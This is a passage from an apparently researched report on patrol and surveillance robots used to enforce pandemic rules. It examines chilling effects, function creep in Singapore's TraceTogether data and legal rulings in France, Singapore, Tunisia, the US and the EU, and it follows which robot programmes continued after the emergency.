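All of this applies equally to fixed cameras and phone detectors. But a promise not to identify people is harder to check with a robot, because the public can't tell by looking at it what software it is running.

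### Do people behave differently around them?

Critics also fear a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activities because they think somebody is watching. EFF wrote in 2020 that surveillance cameras in public places can "chill free expression, movement, and association". *Using drones and UGVs to fight COVID-19*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, cites a researcher's warning about the effect on protest if police kept using drones in this way. Lee Yi Ting, a digital rights activist, told AFP that the Xavier robot added to a sense that Singaporeans "need to watch what they say and what they do".

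These arguments are not backed by measurements, and Isaacs and colleagues also assert the effect without giving data for it. Neo used the word "chilling" about Spot, but was unsure how the robot would react to a person who came close, which is a different fear from that of being monitored. That fear could still keep someone out of the park.

The compliance studies provide some indirect evidence. About half of the people in the street and mall tests ignored a direct request, so a silent robot seems unlikely to make many people give up something lawful. But looking at a phone while walking is trivial, and people might be much more careful at a political meeting if they knew that a robot was sending video to the police. The studies also did not count anyone who stayed away because of the robot.

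Officials who claim that robots deter rule-breaking can't easily dismiss the chilling effect, because both depend on people behaving differently when they feel watched. Someone unsure what is allowed may give up lawful activities as well as forbidden ones.

Lee also said it seemed more dystopian that people were "not responding much to this at all" (Gaubert), a point in some tension with the first. If people were not responding, Xavier had little immediate effect on behaviour, and the danger would instead be that they stop noticing surveillance and therefore stop objecting to it.

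A researcher could test for a chilling effect by comparing attendance at lawful gatherings in similar places with and without robots. During lockdown this would have been almost impossible, because gatherings were against the rules.

The purpose of a patrol probably affects how people feel about it. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (2026), participants who worked in public safety warned that robots may seem intrusive without a clear protective purpose but are welcome for tasks such as finding a missing person. The paper recommends stating what the robots monitor, where, and when staff will act. The participants may be more at ease with such machines than the public is.

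### TraceTogether and function creep

Function creep is the use of a system or its data beyond its original purpose. Singapore had a clear case during the pandemic, although it involved the government's contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, and not robots. TraceTogether used a phone app or a small token to record which users had been close to one another. According to a 2021 speech by an MP from the opposition Workers' Party, ministers had said since at least mid-2020 that the data would be used only to trace COVID-19 contacts.

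On 4 January 2021 an MP asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data in criminal investigations. Desmond Tan, a minister of state, replied that the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain "any data", including this (Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). According to Malay Mail (2021), Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the system, said the next day that the police had used the data once, in a murder investigation. Balakrishnan later took full responsibility for the mistake, according to a news story that NTU (2021), a Singapore university, reposted.

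The government admitted its error on 8 January but defended police access. The digital ministry's statement, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (MDDI, 2021), argues that the police must be able to use the data after a serious crime to bring offenders to justice and protect the public. This is a serious argument, since a murder victim's family would hardly understand why the state held useful evidence and refused to look at it. But by then more than 80 per cent of the population had the app or a token, and people had joined on the understanding that the data was for something else.

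Parliament passed a law on 2 February, as Siew (2021), in *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good*, reports. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) describes its main provisions:

- Police could use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape.
- The limits applied whatever any other law said.
- The maximum fine for officials who misused the data was 20,000 Singapore dollars, compared with 5,000 under the general law on government data. The maximum prison term stayed at two years.
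- After the pandemic, agencies had to stop collecting the data and delete what they held as soon as practicable.

The ministers could say that the system's purpose had not expanded, since a general police power had covered any data the government collected from the start. For people who had relied on the ministers' word, police use of the data was still new, even though it required no new law or change to the system.

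The same power would presumably have covered video from patrol robots. The new limits applied only to contact-tracing systems, so police investigating a lesser offence could have asked for Xavier's recordings but not for TraceTogether data. HTX was open about this sort of use. Michael Lim, Xavier's project manager, said that if something happened near the robot, the control room would "have a trace" (Gaubert). A privacy lawyer, Indulekshmi Rajeswari, told AFP that there were "no privacy law constraints" on the government. Tan had mentioned penalties for officials who misuse data, but those don't limit the purposes that the government itself may approve.

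Equipment can also be put to new uses. Stanley notes that before the pandemic the US Department of Homeland Security had promoted thermal cameras as body scanners in transit stations, and fears that cameras bought to detect fevers would end up doing that job. EFF also expected such hardware to outlast the emergency. Stanley adds that a check that makes people queue and hold still is likely to disappear when the emergency ends because everybody finds it a nuisance, while a thermal camera that measures people from a distance bothers nobody and can easily stay. By the same reasoning, a robot that takes temperatures as it passes is more likely to stay than a nurse at a door.

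The obvious answer to critics' objections is to set end dates and deletion rules. The Singapore trials of Spot and Xavier both had end dates. Knightscope says it deletes video at set intervals unless someone needs it as evidence. Project Ploughshares wanted security measures to last only as long as the health crisis required.

Xavier's reminders could also have become automatic fines, as the Techgoondu writer imagined, but the agencies would have needed to identify people as well as detect them. Isaacs and colleagues ask which laws people want a machine to enforce every time. They suggest that many would accept constant enforcement against lorries blocking bus lanes but not against jaywalking.

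### The robot dog in Honolulu

Critics also argued that the burden of robot surveillance falls mostly on people with little power. Isaacs and colleagues point out that American police use surveillance technology disproportionately in poorer communities and communities of colour, and say experts expect the same with robots.

Honolulu's police bought a Spot robot for 150,045 dollars with federal pandemic relief money, the Hawaii news site Civil Beat (2021) reported. According to city spending data, it was for taking temperatures at a police-run tent site where homeless people could camp legally overnight and were promised referrals to services. The police had received about 40 million dollars in relief money, compared with 25 million for the city's fund to help households with rent, utility bills and childcare.

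The police had a reasonable case for using Spot. An assistant chief told Civil Beat (2025) that some people at the site had COVID-19, and that staff who might have caught it had to quarantine for up to two weeks. Spot let officers interview people and take temperatures without standing beside them, and it carried a tablet for video medical appointments. Smart Cities Dive reported that another officer told a council meeting the robot could work on difficult ground with no infrastructure.

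An officer, Mike Lambert, estimated that Spot would save between 117,000 and 242,760 dollars in 90 days, counting officers' pay and the cost of quarantine (Vice's *Police Outsourcing Human Interaction With Homeless People to Boston Dynamics' Robot Dog*). That is about 1,300 to 2,700 dollars a day, which would have paid for the robot in two to four months of daily use. In 2021 the police used it more than 100 times. At Lambert's daily rate, 100 uses would have saved 130,000 to 270,000 dollars. Each use probably saved much less, since according to logs obtained by Vice, the robot often did "dinner" duty, and on some days a lost signal or the weather kept it from working at all.

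Wookie Kim of the ACLU in Hawaii called the use of robots in homeless people's healthcare "dehumanizing" and said the police had bought a toy and then looked for a problem it could solve. A federal review found the purchase legally permissible, but that doesn't settle either complaint. Part of Kim's objection is to the robot's form, since a fixed thermometer or a video screen on a table would also have kept people apart without a robot dog. The police's reply about difficult ground partly justifies using a robot with legs, but it doesn't explain why they chose the homeless site to try it.

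The accounts in Civil Beat and Vice quote nobody who lived at the site and don't make clear whether people could refuse the robot and stay. Stanley insists that people have a right to leave a temperature check, but that right is of little use to someone who would then have to sleep where it is illegal.

Singapore's use of robots in migrant workers' dormitories raises the same problem. By May 2020 Singapore had over 29,000 cases, mostly among migrant workers in dormitories, Gadgets 360 reports. The authorities used robots there partly because of these infections. That is a better reason than convenience, but it doesn't give the residents any say in how the police watched them.

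Unreliable detection can make unequal treatment worse. Stanley argues that when a device gives ambiguous results, its operators use their own judgement, and some resort to racial profiling. People with long-lasting fevers from cancer or infection would also set off the alarm repeatedly. Stanley therefore wants staff to talk to anyone a check flags, and to offer another way in to people who would otherwise lose access to a court or a benefits office.

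## What did the law allow?

An agency that could answer all of these objections would still need legal authority to send out a robot. Five questions largely settle whether it has that authority:

- Which law gives the agency the power to watch people in this way?
- Are the images personal data, meaning information about someone who can be identified? If so, data-protection law usually applies.
- Does the robot collect health data, which many countries protect more strictly?
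- How long may the agency keep what the robot records?
- Who may see it, and may they pass it on?

The answers varied a great deal between countries. France has the fullest set of rulings, although they concern police drones and not ground robots.

### The Paris drone case

On 18 March 2020, the day after France's lockdown began, the Paris police started flying drones to look for illegal gatherings. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, stopped the flights in its *Ordonnance du 18 mai 2020* (2020), which describes how they worked. One drone flew at a time and filmed for two to three hours a day on average. It had a zoom lens and a loudspeaker through which the police could broadcast messages. The pilot sent live pictures to the command centre, where an officer decided whether to act, for example by sending a patrol. The drone was operated remotely, much like PGuard in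 Tunis, but it watched whole areas and did not question individuals.

Two campaign groups, La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), asked a Paris court to stop the flights. The court refused on 5 May, and the groups appealed.

The police argued that the images weren't personal data because nobody used them to identify anyone. Under a police note of 14 May, the day before the appeal hearing, drones flew at 80 to 100 metres, filmed with a wide angle and no zoom, and no longer carried a memory card. The purpose was to find gatherings so that officers could break them up, not to identify or punish the people in them.

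The judge accepted much of this. Finding gatherings was a legitimate aim, and flights that followed the note would not in themselves seriously infringe anyone's freedoms. The police still lost, for these reasons:

1. Under the EU directive on police data, personal data means information about an "identified or identifiable" person. The police therefore could not win just by showing that they identified nobody.
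2. The drones had a zoom and could fly lower than the note allowed. No technical device prevented the police from collecting pictures that identified people, so the judge treated the data as personal.
3. Collecting images, sending them to a command centre and using them there is "processing" under the directive, even if nobody records them.
4. French law requires a ministerial order or a decree before the state processes personal data for police purposes. The data-protection authority, the CNIL, must first publish an opinion on it. The Paris police had no such text.

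The judge concluded that the flights were a serious and clearly illegal breach of the right to privacy. The health emergency allowed the government to restrict freedoms, but the government still needed a legal text to use the drones. The state had to stop using drones to monitor compliance with the health rules in Paris until it adopted such a text or fitted the drones with technology that made it impossible to identify people, however the police used them.

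*Les drones produisent-ils des données personnelles ?*, an academic commentary, questions whether a judge can find that a device has already violated a freedom when its harmful use is only possible. The judge's reasoning does cover almost any good camera. But the police had put their limits on its use in writing only one day before the hearing and could have changed them just as quickly, so a test based on those limits would not have protected anyone for long.

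Operators of fixed security cameras in France must set them so that they don't film building entrances or the inside of homes. The LDH argued in *Drones : la police interdite de vols* (2020) that a drone inevitably films such places.

### The data-protection authority's sanction

The Paris police then added software that blurred people in the video sent to the command centre, and kept using drones to watch large events. In December 2020 the Conseil d'État (2020) ruled against this too, because the police still collected clear images before blurring them.

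The CNIL had been investigating the interior ministry since May 2020. Its *Délibération SAN-2021-003 du 12 janvier 2021* (2021) found that police in Paris and Cergy-Pontoise and gendarmes in Haute-Garonne had used camera drones to check compliance with lockdown. The Paris police had also used them at demonstrations and in drug investigations. A test flight that inspectors requested in July confirmed that people could be identified in the footage.

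The ministry said that blurring took the images outside data-protection law. The CNIL disagreed for three reasons. Pilots saw unblurred images, which they needed to fly safely. The police had recorded unblurred video for criminal investigations. Engineers could remove the blurring, though this was laborious.

The CNIL made two other findings that are directly relevant to patrol robots. First, the ministry had not carried out an impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people's rights, although filming people from the air without their knowledge clearly called for one. Second, police in Cergy-Pontoise and Haute-Garonne said they had informed the public through a loudspeaker message telling people to disperse. The CNIL did not accept this as notice, because the law requires agencies to tell people who is responsible for the data, why they are collecting it and how to complain.

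The CNIL reprimanded the ministry and ordered it to stop capturing personal data with drones until a law or regulation allowed it, but imposed no fine. The CNIL issued an order and not just a formal warning partly because the ministry had said that drones were now an operational necessity and that it would not give them up even temporarily.

### How France made police drones legal

Parliament's first attempt to legislate on drones failed in May 2021, when the Conseil constitutionnel, which checks whether laws comply with the constitution, struck down the drone provisions of a security law. La Quadrature du Net (2021) explains that it also struck down an article on cameras in police vehicles because the law gave police too much freedom not to tell the public about the filming.

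A second law followed in January 2022 and a decree in April 2023. In December 2024 the Conseil d'État rejected challenges to the decree from the LDH, La Quadrature du Net and others. The police must now get written permission from the prefect, the state's representative in each department, who must check that less intrusive means would not work or would put officers in serious danger. Permission covers a limited area for up to three months, and the prefect can renew it. Officers may watch the video only for as long as the operation requires. Afterwards they must lock it away and delete it within seven days, unless they need it for legal proceedings or keep an anonymised copy for training.

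The CNIL's *Les caméras aéroportées (notamment les drones)* (2025) lists six purposes for which police may use drones: protecting places at particular risk of crime, keeping order at gatherings that could cause serious disturbances, preventing terrorism, managing traffic, guarding borders and rescuing people. Enforcing health rules is not one of them. In a new lockdown, police might argue that a banned gathering threatens public order, but a quiet picnic would be very unlikely to count as a serious disturbance.

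Courts still enforce the limits. *Les drones de la gendarmerie interdits de vol en Haute-Savoie* (Boero, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an administrative court suspended the gendarmerie's use of rescue drones in Haute-Savoie because the prefect's permission was too broad. Town police forces may not use drones at all. A bill to allow this in some cases passed the Senate in February 2026 but had not reached the floor of the National Assembly as of September, according to *Le projet de loi sur les polices municipales va-t-il être enterré ?* (Lemarc, 2026).

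Meanwhile, France has allowed wider use of video analytics. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that a law passed in summer 2026 extends until 2030 the trial that began around the Paris Olympics. Police could previously use the software only around particular events, but they may now also use it near buildings and public places at special risk of terrorism or serious violence, for three months at a time with no limit on renewals. La Quadrature du Net, which opposes the technology, expects this use to become almost permanent.

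### What the French reasoning means for a ground robot

A ground robot would probably fail the test of 18 May more clearly than the drones did, because its camera is a few metres from people's faces, not 80 metres above them. A French judge would not have accepted GovTech's assurance that Spot collected no personal data in the Singapore park unless the robot was technically unable to send or store a recognisable picture.

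In principle, a robot that drives itself could count people on its own computer and send only the number. This is much harder with a remotely operated robot, because the operator needs a clear view to steer, and the CNIL found, in the case of drone pilots, that such a view is itself processing of personal data. In this respect, a robot that works alone could be easier to make lawful than one controlled by an officer.

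Otherwise the police would need a legal text, and the 2022 drone rules don't provide one. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Consolidation* (2022) shows that they form a chapter on cameras on uncrewed aircraft, within a wider part of the Internal Security Code on mobile cameras. Lawmakers could add a chapter for ground robots, but if they copied the drone rules, several of the pandemic robots would not comply:

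| Rule for French police drones | Pandemic robots that would conflict with it |
|---|---|
| No sound recording or capture | PGuard, MATAR 3.0 and Xavier, which let staff hold conversations |
| No facial recognition, on the drone or afterwards | The patrol robot at Guangzhou Railway Station |
| No automatic link to other personal data | The Hong Kong robot advertised with a blacklist check |
| Only the six listed purposes | Any robot whose only job was to enforce distancing or masks |

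Some of the CNIL's concerns about drones would be weaker for a patrol robot. The CNIL considered drones risky partly because people often don't notice them, whereas a patrol robot is hard to miss and has room for a sign with the agency's name and a contact address. Privacy at home would still be a concern, since a robot on a pavement passes front doors and ground-floor windows at eye level.

### Is a temperature health data?

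EU law treats personal data as health data if it reveals something about a person's health. A temperature reading attached to a picture of a face would normally qualify, but a reading that nobody can connect to a person would not.

In June 2020, the Conseil d'État ruled on two uses of thermal cameras in Lisses, a town south of Paris. The town had put a fixed camera in a municipal building, where people could choose to check themselves. Nobody else saw the result, and the camera kept no record, so the judge let it stay. In the town's schools, staff used handheld thermal cameras on pupils and teachers and sent home anyone with a high reading. The judge treated this as processing health data without a valid legal basis and ordered the town to stop.

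By this standard, the robots that alerted staff or kept a photograph of someone with a high temperature were handling health data. EU law lets health services process such data for medical care, so a hospital such as the one in Antwerp can justify this more easily than police can. The Conseil d'État confirmed in 2024 that French police may use health data only when it is absolutely necessary. That would be difficult to show for fever checks in a crowd, because most alarms would be false and many infected people have no fever.

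### Singapore

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 requires companies to have a reason for collecting personal data, to protect it and to delete it when they no longer need it. These duties do not apply to public agencies, so the parks board and the water agency could run Spot and O-R3 without meeting them. Until February 2021, the exemption also covered companies acting for an agency. Since then, a contractor on a project like Xavier has had duties under the Act, though a company that only handles data on someone else's instructions has fewer.

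Applying the act to agencies might have made little difference to the filming, because companies don't need consent to collect data that anyone could reasonably observe in a place open to the public. That covers most of what a robot records on a park path. The greater effect would have been on data storage and on who could investigate a complaint.

Other rules do bind the agencies. The Public Sector (Governance) Act of 2018 controls how they share data with one another and makes it a crime for an official to disclose data without authority or misuse it for gain. The Official Secrets Act also punishes leaks, and internal government manuals set security standards.

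The government justifies having two sets of rules by saying that citizens expect agencies to work together, and that agencies could not do so if each had to ask for consent again. This is reasonable for something like a housing application but less convincing for video of people who never applied for anything. Xavier served five agencies at once, and the governance act also makes it easier for agencies to share data, because a minister can direct them to do so for purposes that include supporting a "whole-of-government approach".

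The main gap is in oversight, because the data-protection commission can investigate and fine a company but not a ministry, which mostly answers to other parts of the government. Singapore's constitution also has no express right to privacy, so people filmed by a robot would have had little basis for a case like the one in Paris. The government did accept a strict legal limit on police use of contact-tracing data, which Parliament imposed after a public outcry.

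In April 2020 Singapore's Parliament passed the COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act, which let the health minister restrict movement and gatherings and appoint enforcement officers. The robots only reminded people of those restrictions, so they needed no enforcement powers.

### Tunisia

PGuard's patrols relied on emergency powers. Inkyfada's *COVID-19 in Tunisia* (2020), an investigation by an independent news outlet working with a coalition of rights groups, traces these powers to two articles of the constitution. Article 80 allowed the president to take exceptional measures, and President Kais Saïed used it to impose the curfew and then the lockdown. Article 70 allowed parliament to let the government make laws by decree for up to two months, which parliament did on 4 April by 178 votes to 17, with 2 abstentions.

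Under Tunisia's constitution, after 30 days parliament could ask the Constitutional Court to review measures taken under Article 80. But the court did not exist, because political deadlock had prevented its creation for years. Johanna Wagman of Lawyers Without Borders told Inkyfada that nobody could therefore check whether such measures were constitutional.

Wagman also criticised the lockdown decree for not specifying the exceptions, how officers should assess them or the penalties. People couldn't know in advance whether they were breaking the law. A decree-law set the penalty, a fine of 50 dinars, only on 17 April, almost a month after the lockdown began. With no clear list of exceptions, the officer operating a PGuard had to decide on the spot whether buying cigarettes was a good enough reason to be out.

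The interior ministry reported more than 5,000 arrests for breaking the curfew or lockdown, and more than 20,000 people received fines. Police also took about 75,000 driving licences and vehicle registration cards. Wagman said no law allowed this for such offences, while the ministry's spokesman called it an administrative decision made with the judiciary. Rights groups collected several accounts of officers beating people, and the spokesman promised the ministry would act on any proven abuse.

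These accounts concern human officers, and Inkyfada does not mention the robots, so they aren't evidence that PGuard operators abused anyone. But the same defects in the rules applied to stops by robot, and a person stopped by a robot would find it harder to know which officer to complain about.

Tunisia had a data-protection law dating from 2004, and its 2014 constitution protected personal information. The 2004 law exempts public bodies from several of its requirements when they act for public security, so it probably placed few limits on what the police did with pictures of identity cards. Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now told Inkyfada that reforming the law should be the priority. Instead, the government used its decree powers to introduce a unique identification number for every citizen, which critics thought had little to do with the epidemic. The head of the data-protection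 authority replied that the state needed the number to know whom to pay social aid. Parliament regained its full powers in June, but by the end of the month it had not debated any of the government's 35 decree-laws.

### The United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have generally asked whether police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society regards as reasonable. The amendment usually doesn't protect what people knowingly show to the public. A police officer needs no warrant to watch a park, and police normally wouldn't need one to use a robot that sees only what the officer could see.

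The Supreme Court has set limits on police use of technology that reveals more than an officer could see. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that police had needed a warrant before aiming a thermal imager at a house to look for lamps used to grow cannabis. The decision depended on the special protection of the home, so it does not settle whether police may measure the skin temperature of someone on a pavement, which an officer also cannot see.

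In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of records showing which masts a suspect's mobile phone had used. The court held that getting even seven days of such records was a search, because tracking a person over time gives a detailed picture of their life that traditional surveillance could not. It said the ruling did not call ordinary security cameras into question.

A federal appeals court applied this to a programme that ran during the pandemic. In 2020, planes photographed about 90 per cent of Baltimore for many hours a day, and the police kept the pictures for 45 days. Each person appeared only as a dot, but police could follow a dot back to a house. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the court held by 8 votes to 7 that it was unconstitutional for police to use these pictures without a warrant.

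One robot on a fixed route falls far short of this because it sees each spot only briefly. The legal risk would grow with a large fleet, long data storage and software that links sightings of the same person by face or phone. Courts have not settled how many robots or days would be too many. The amendment also restricts only the government, so it does not apply to a shopping mall that hires a robot unless the mall is acting for the police.

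Some cities, including Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco, require the police to get the council's approval, after a public hearing, before they acquire surveillance technology. New York City's weaker version became law in July 2020. It requires the police to publish a policy for each technology and take public comments, but not to get the council's consent.

A California law of 2021 lets police acquire and use military equipment only under a policy that their governing body has approved in public. The law's list of such equipment includes "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles", which clearly covers a robot like PGuard. It is less clear whether the law covers a robot that follows its own route, since a police force could argue that nobody is piloting it.

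### Facial recognition under the EU's AI Act

The robots mostly detected people without identifying them. The EU's AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence according to risk, treats detection and identification very differently. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists "real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement purposes in publicly accessible spaces" among nine banned practices. This ban has applied since February 2025 and covers live facial recognition by police in streets, parks and stations, whether the camera is on a pole or a robot.

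The ban has three exceptions. Police may use facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent terrorist threat, or to find suspects in a short list of very serious crimes (Magenta, 2026, *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*). A country must pass its own law before its police can use an exception, and each use normally needs advance approval from a judge or an independent authority.

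Enforcing pandemic rules fits none of these exceptions. European police would break the ban today if they used a robot like Guangzhou's, which ran facial recognition on people without masks. A robot that only detected missing masks would not break it, because it would not identify anyone.

Enforcement was still unsettled in late 2026. On 30 July, a statement from Brussels described the ban as already applicable and due to become enforceable before the end of the year, according to *Ue* (2026), an ANSA news agency report reposted by La Provincia Unica TV. At the time, the EU was warning Italy about its plans for real-time facial recognition. Italy switched the technology on anyway, McConvey reported on 1 October (*Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, 2026). Its use is legal only if Italian police keep to the ban's three exceptions.

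The act classes matching faces in stored video as high-risk and permits it under conditions such as human oversight and record-keeping. Those conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the regulation was published on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. The conditions will now apply to stand-alone biometric systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, police who run a robot's recordings through facial recognition software must mainly comply with data-protection law, which allows them to use biometric or health data only when strictly necessary.

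## Did the robots stay after the emergency?

Stanley and the Electronic Frontier Foundation both expected equipment bought for the pandemic to outlast it. Distancing and mask checks lost their purpose when governments lifted the rules, so the prediction is mainly about the machines and the agencies that ran them. An agency could keep the same robot for a new job, replace it with a newer model, or go back to patrolling on foot.

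### Singapore's park and town-centre robots

Singapore's best-known pandemic robots do not appear to have become permanent patrols. O-R3 stopped patrolling Bedok Reservoir in August 2020. By October 2021, the country's building regulator and the construction firm Gammon were testing the Spot robot once used to remind visitors to Bishan-Ang Mo Kio Park to stand apart. In this test, part of a GovTech project, Spot was to carry a laser scanner around worksites and send the scans over 5G for checking, according to the Singapore Land Authority's *Robot Dog to Conduct Scans at Worksites* (2021), which summarises a Straits Times story.

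A worksite suits Spot better than a park, because the site's managers can keep untrained people away from the robot, as Boston Dynamics advises. Using Spot there also involves much less surveillance of the public. In this case, the robot stayed in use after the emergency, but the surveillance ended.

Xavier's three-week trial in Toa Payoh Central ended in September 2021. NCS, whose software controlled the robot remotely, describes only that trial on its 2023 page *Enhancing public health and safety with autonomous robots*. NCS says Xavier reduced the staff needed for foot patrols, but gives no figures for hours saved, offences found or false alarms. Without those figures, nobody outside the project can tell whether the agencies dropped Xavier because it worked badly, because it cost too much or because they had only ever planned a three-week trial.

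### Patrol robots at Changi Airport

The Singapore police did adopt patrol robots for regular duty. In April 2023 they put two at Changi Airport's Terminal 4, according to Inquirer Technology's *Police robots keep Singapore Airport safe* (2023). The robots patrol by themselves, and each has a two-way link for officers to talk with the public and a camera on an extendable mast that lets staff in the airport police's operations room see over a crowd. At an incident, a robot can use its siren, flashing lights and loudspeaker to keep bystanders back until officers arrive (Singapore Police Force's *Operationalisation Of Patrol Robots At Changi Airport Terminal 4* (2023)).

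None of these functions relates to health rules. The police have not described any software on the Changi robots that looks for particular offences, as Xavier's software did. The robots mainly give officers a movable camera and loudspeaker.

The project also began before the pandemic. The airport robots followed "more than five years of small-scale trials", according to a June 2023 AFP report in Dawn, so the trials must have started by mid-2018. An AFP photograph in The Vibes' *Singapore to put more police robots on the streets* (2023) shows a police robot patrolling the 33rd ASEAN summit in Singapore in November 2018. AFP attributes the wider rollout to a shortage of workers, citing the country's small population and low birth rate. HTX mentioned the same shortage when it tested Xavier.

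Singapore's police planned in June 2023 to use patrol robots across the island, but expansion has been slow. The Singapore Police Force's *From Frontlines to Frontiers* (2026) announced that the robots would go to more Changi terminals and to selected public transport sites from 2027. The new robots will also carry defibrillators and let people request a video call with an officer.

Changi gained other kinds of robot in the meantime. GIBSON, which has been on trial in Terminal 4's departure hall since July 2025, patrols alone or carries an officer. Officers can call it with a phone app and ride it to an incident (Singapore Police Force's *GIBSON* (2025)). Another police robot, PETER, warns drivers who stop too long outside the Jewel shopping complex, according to a VnExpress story reposted by the business chamber FCC Singapore (2026).

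The police have not published an evaluation of any of these airport robots. The only staffing figure they gave in May 2026 was for an uncrewed boat, still on trial, which had replaced one crewed patrol twice a week since March.

### New York drops Spot and buys it again

New York's police sent Spot into dangerous scenes ahead of officers and did not use it to enforce pandemic rules. But they leased it in September 2020 and gave it up in April 2021, so the case gives some indication of whether the pandemic had made the public more willing to accept police robots.

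Connecticut Public (2021) reports that the New York police cancelled their roughly 94,000-dollar lease of the Digidog robot four months early. An official blamed criticism that the robot represented militarised policing and the treatment of low-income communities, according to CBS New York's *NYPD Ends Contract With 'Digidog' Early After Public Backlash*. The police had used the robot three times that year.

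A new mayor, Eric Adams, brought Spot back in April 2023. ABC7 New York's *Mayor Adams and NYPD roll out high-tech crimefighting tools in Times Square* (2023) reports that the police bought two for 74,000 dollars each. These had more equipment than the leased one, including thermal cameras and arms that can open doors. A city watchdog examined both purchases and counted only two uses in 2023, one of them by the fire department after a parking garage collapsed, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024).

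Spot's return did not bring robot patrols to New York. The police's internal guide already banned using it for surveillance or routine patrol. The public policy of February 2026 repeats the ban and extends it to crowd control (NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026)). An operator at the scene must drive the robot throughout, and the police keep none of its video. The police issued the public policy partly because the city tightened its surveillance law in 2025. They had previously covered Spot in a general policy on cameras, which the New York City Department of Investigation thought hid the robot's abilities from the public.

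### The K5 in Times Square station

New York also tested a robot built for patrol. In September 2023 a Knightscope K5, a 398-pound (181-kilogram) machine on wheels, began working in Times Square subway station from midnight to 6 a.m. The mayor announced a two-month trial in which a police officer would accompany the robot at all times. The trial lasted until February 2024.

The K5 can drive itself, but it needed frequent breaks to charge and couldn't use stairs, according to an AFP report in the Borneo Bulletin, *New York bins subway surveillance robot*. A security officer who worked nearby said that the police would "never let it do anything" and that it rarely left its charging station (Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*). The officer escorting it was there partly to stop people vandalising it. As with Spot in Singapore, one robot took up one officer's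 shift, so the trial could not have saved staff time.

City officials first said they were looking at options for the K5's next deployment, but by May 2024 the police had no plans to use it again. The New York City Department of Investigation asked for records of the trial's results but received only a deployment plan dated two weeks after the trial started, so it could not determine whether the police had followed their own rules.

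The mayor's promise that the robot would not record audio also seems to have been wrong. According to the police's policy, the robot kept video and sound for 30 days, and the watchdog found this part of the policy accurate.

### Other American patrols

The Times Square robot was one of many that American customers gave up. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, written with the nonprofit news outlet Proof News, reports that, as of 2026, at least 21 security robot programmes had started in the United States since 2015 and at least 13 had ended. Some of the other eight may also have ended, since some owners didn't answer the reporters' questions. Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* covered the count in August 2026.

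The reasons for ending varied:

- Dublin, Ohio, stopped a two-year K5 trial in a park after less than ten months, in May 2026. The robot had identified no crimes and led to no tickets or arrests. Antipov (2026), in *Робокоп с Aliexpress*, puts the cost at 67,000 dollars.
- San Antonio's airport tested a K5 for a month in 2024 and turned down a one-year lease at 21,000 dollars. The robot had trouble finding its way, scanning badges and responding to door alarms.
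- Salem, Oregon, ended a three-month trial of three Daxbots, which had patrolled a parking garage, in April 2026. The city had no more money for robot security.

Salem's results show how hard these trials are to judge. Complaints about the garage fell sharply after the robots left, but the city had also installed measures to slow traffic there. A police sergeant could not say whether those measures or a lasting effect of the patrols explained the drop. A comparison with a similar garage that had neither robots nor traffic measures would have helped.

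Knightscope has changed its plans and bought a company that supplies human guards. Its chief executive, William Santana Li, now argues for combining guards with robots. Several pandemic patrols worked in a similar way in practice, although their organisers had presented the robots as a way to save staff.

American agencies are still buying Spot, but mostly for dangerous jobs. Seattle's bomb squad bought one for $360,000 in 2026 and plans to get another (TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog*, 2026). The federal immigration agency, ICE, wants to spend up to $2 million on remotely operated Spots to inspect places that may be unsafe (ABC7 New York's *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs*, 2026). Some robot dogs patrol guarded sites. Videos in 2024 showed the Secret Service's robot dogs at Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida estate.

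### China, India and Tunisia

Chinese police were using robots in public in 2026, but mainly for traffic. On 1 May, Hangzhou put 15 wheeled robots dressed as traffic officers at busy junctions. The robots detect riders who stop beyond the line or have no helmet and speak to them directly, as when one told "the gentleman in black" to move back behind the line. If a rider ignores three reminders, the system saves the evidence and sends it to a police centre (People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026)).

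The Hangzhou robots go further than most pandemic robots did. The Gosuncn robots of 2020 reported people to the authorities, and Xavier showed people a message, but the Hangzhou robots warn individual riders and then report those who don't comply. The software has to track the same rider through three reminders, which is easier at a red light than in a moving crowd. People's Daily, a state newspaper, doesn't mention whether reported riders are fined.

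The article reports that the robots gave more than 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours of service. If those hours are the total for all 15 robots, each one worked for about 43 hours in eight weeks, or about three-quarters of an hour a day. That fits poorly with an officer's claim in the article that the robots can stay on duty for long periods. The article also gives no figure for how many warnings were correct or how many riders obeyed.

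Other Chinese robots have patrol duties. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot that can follow preset routes gave traffic warnings at the race on 1 November 2026. Later that month, the Chinese state broadcaster CRI (2026) showed a police patrol robot with 360-degree cameras on duty at Changsha South railway station. Neither source mentions the Gosuncn robots or the one at Guangzhou's station, so the two reports do not show whether any machine from 2020 stayed in service.

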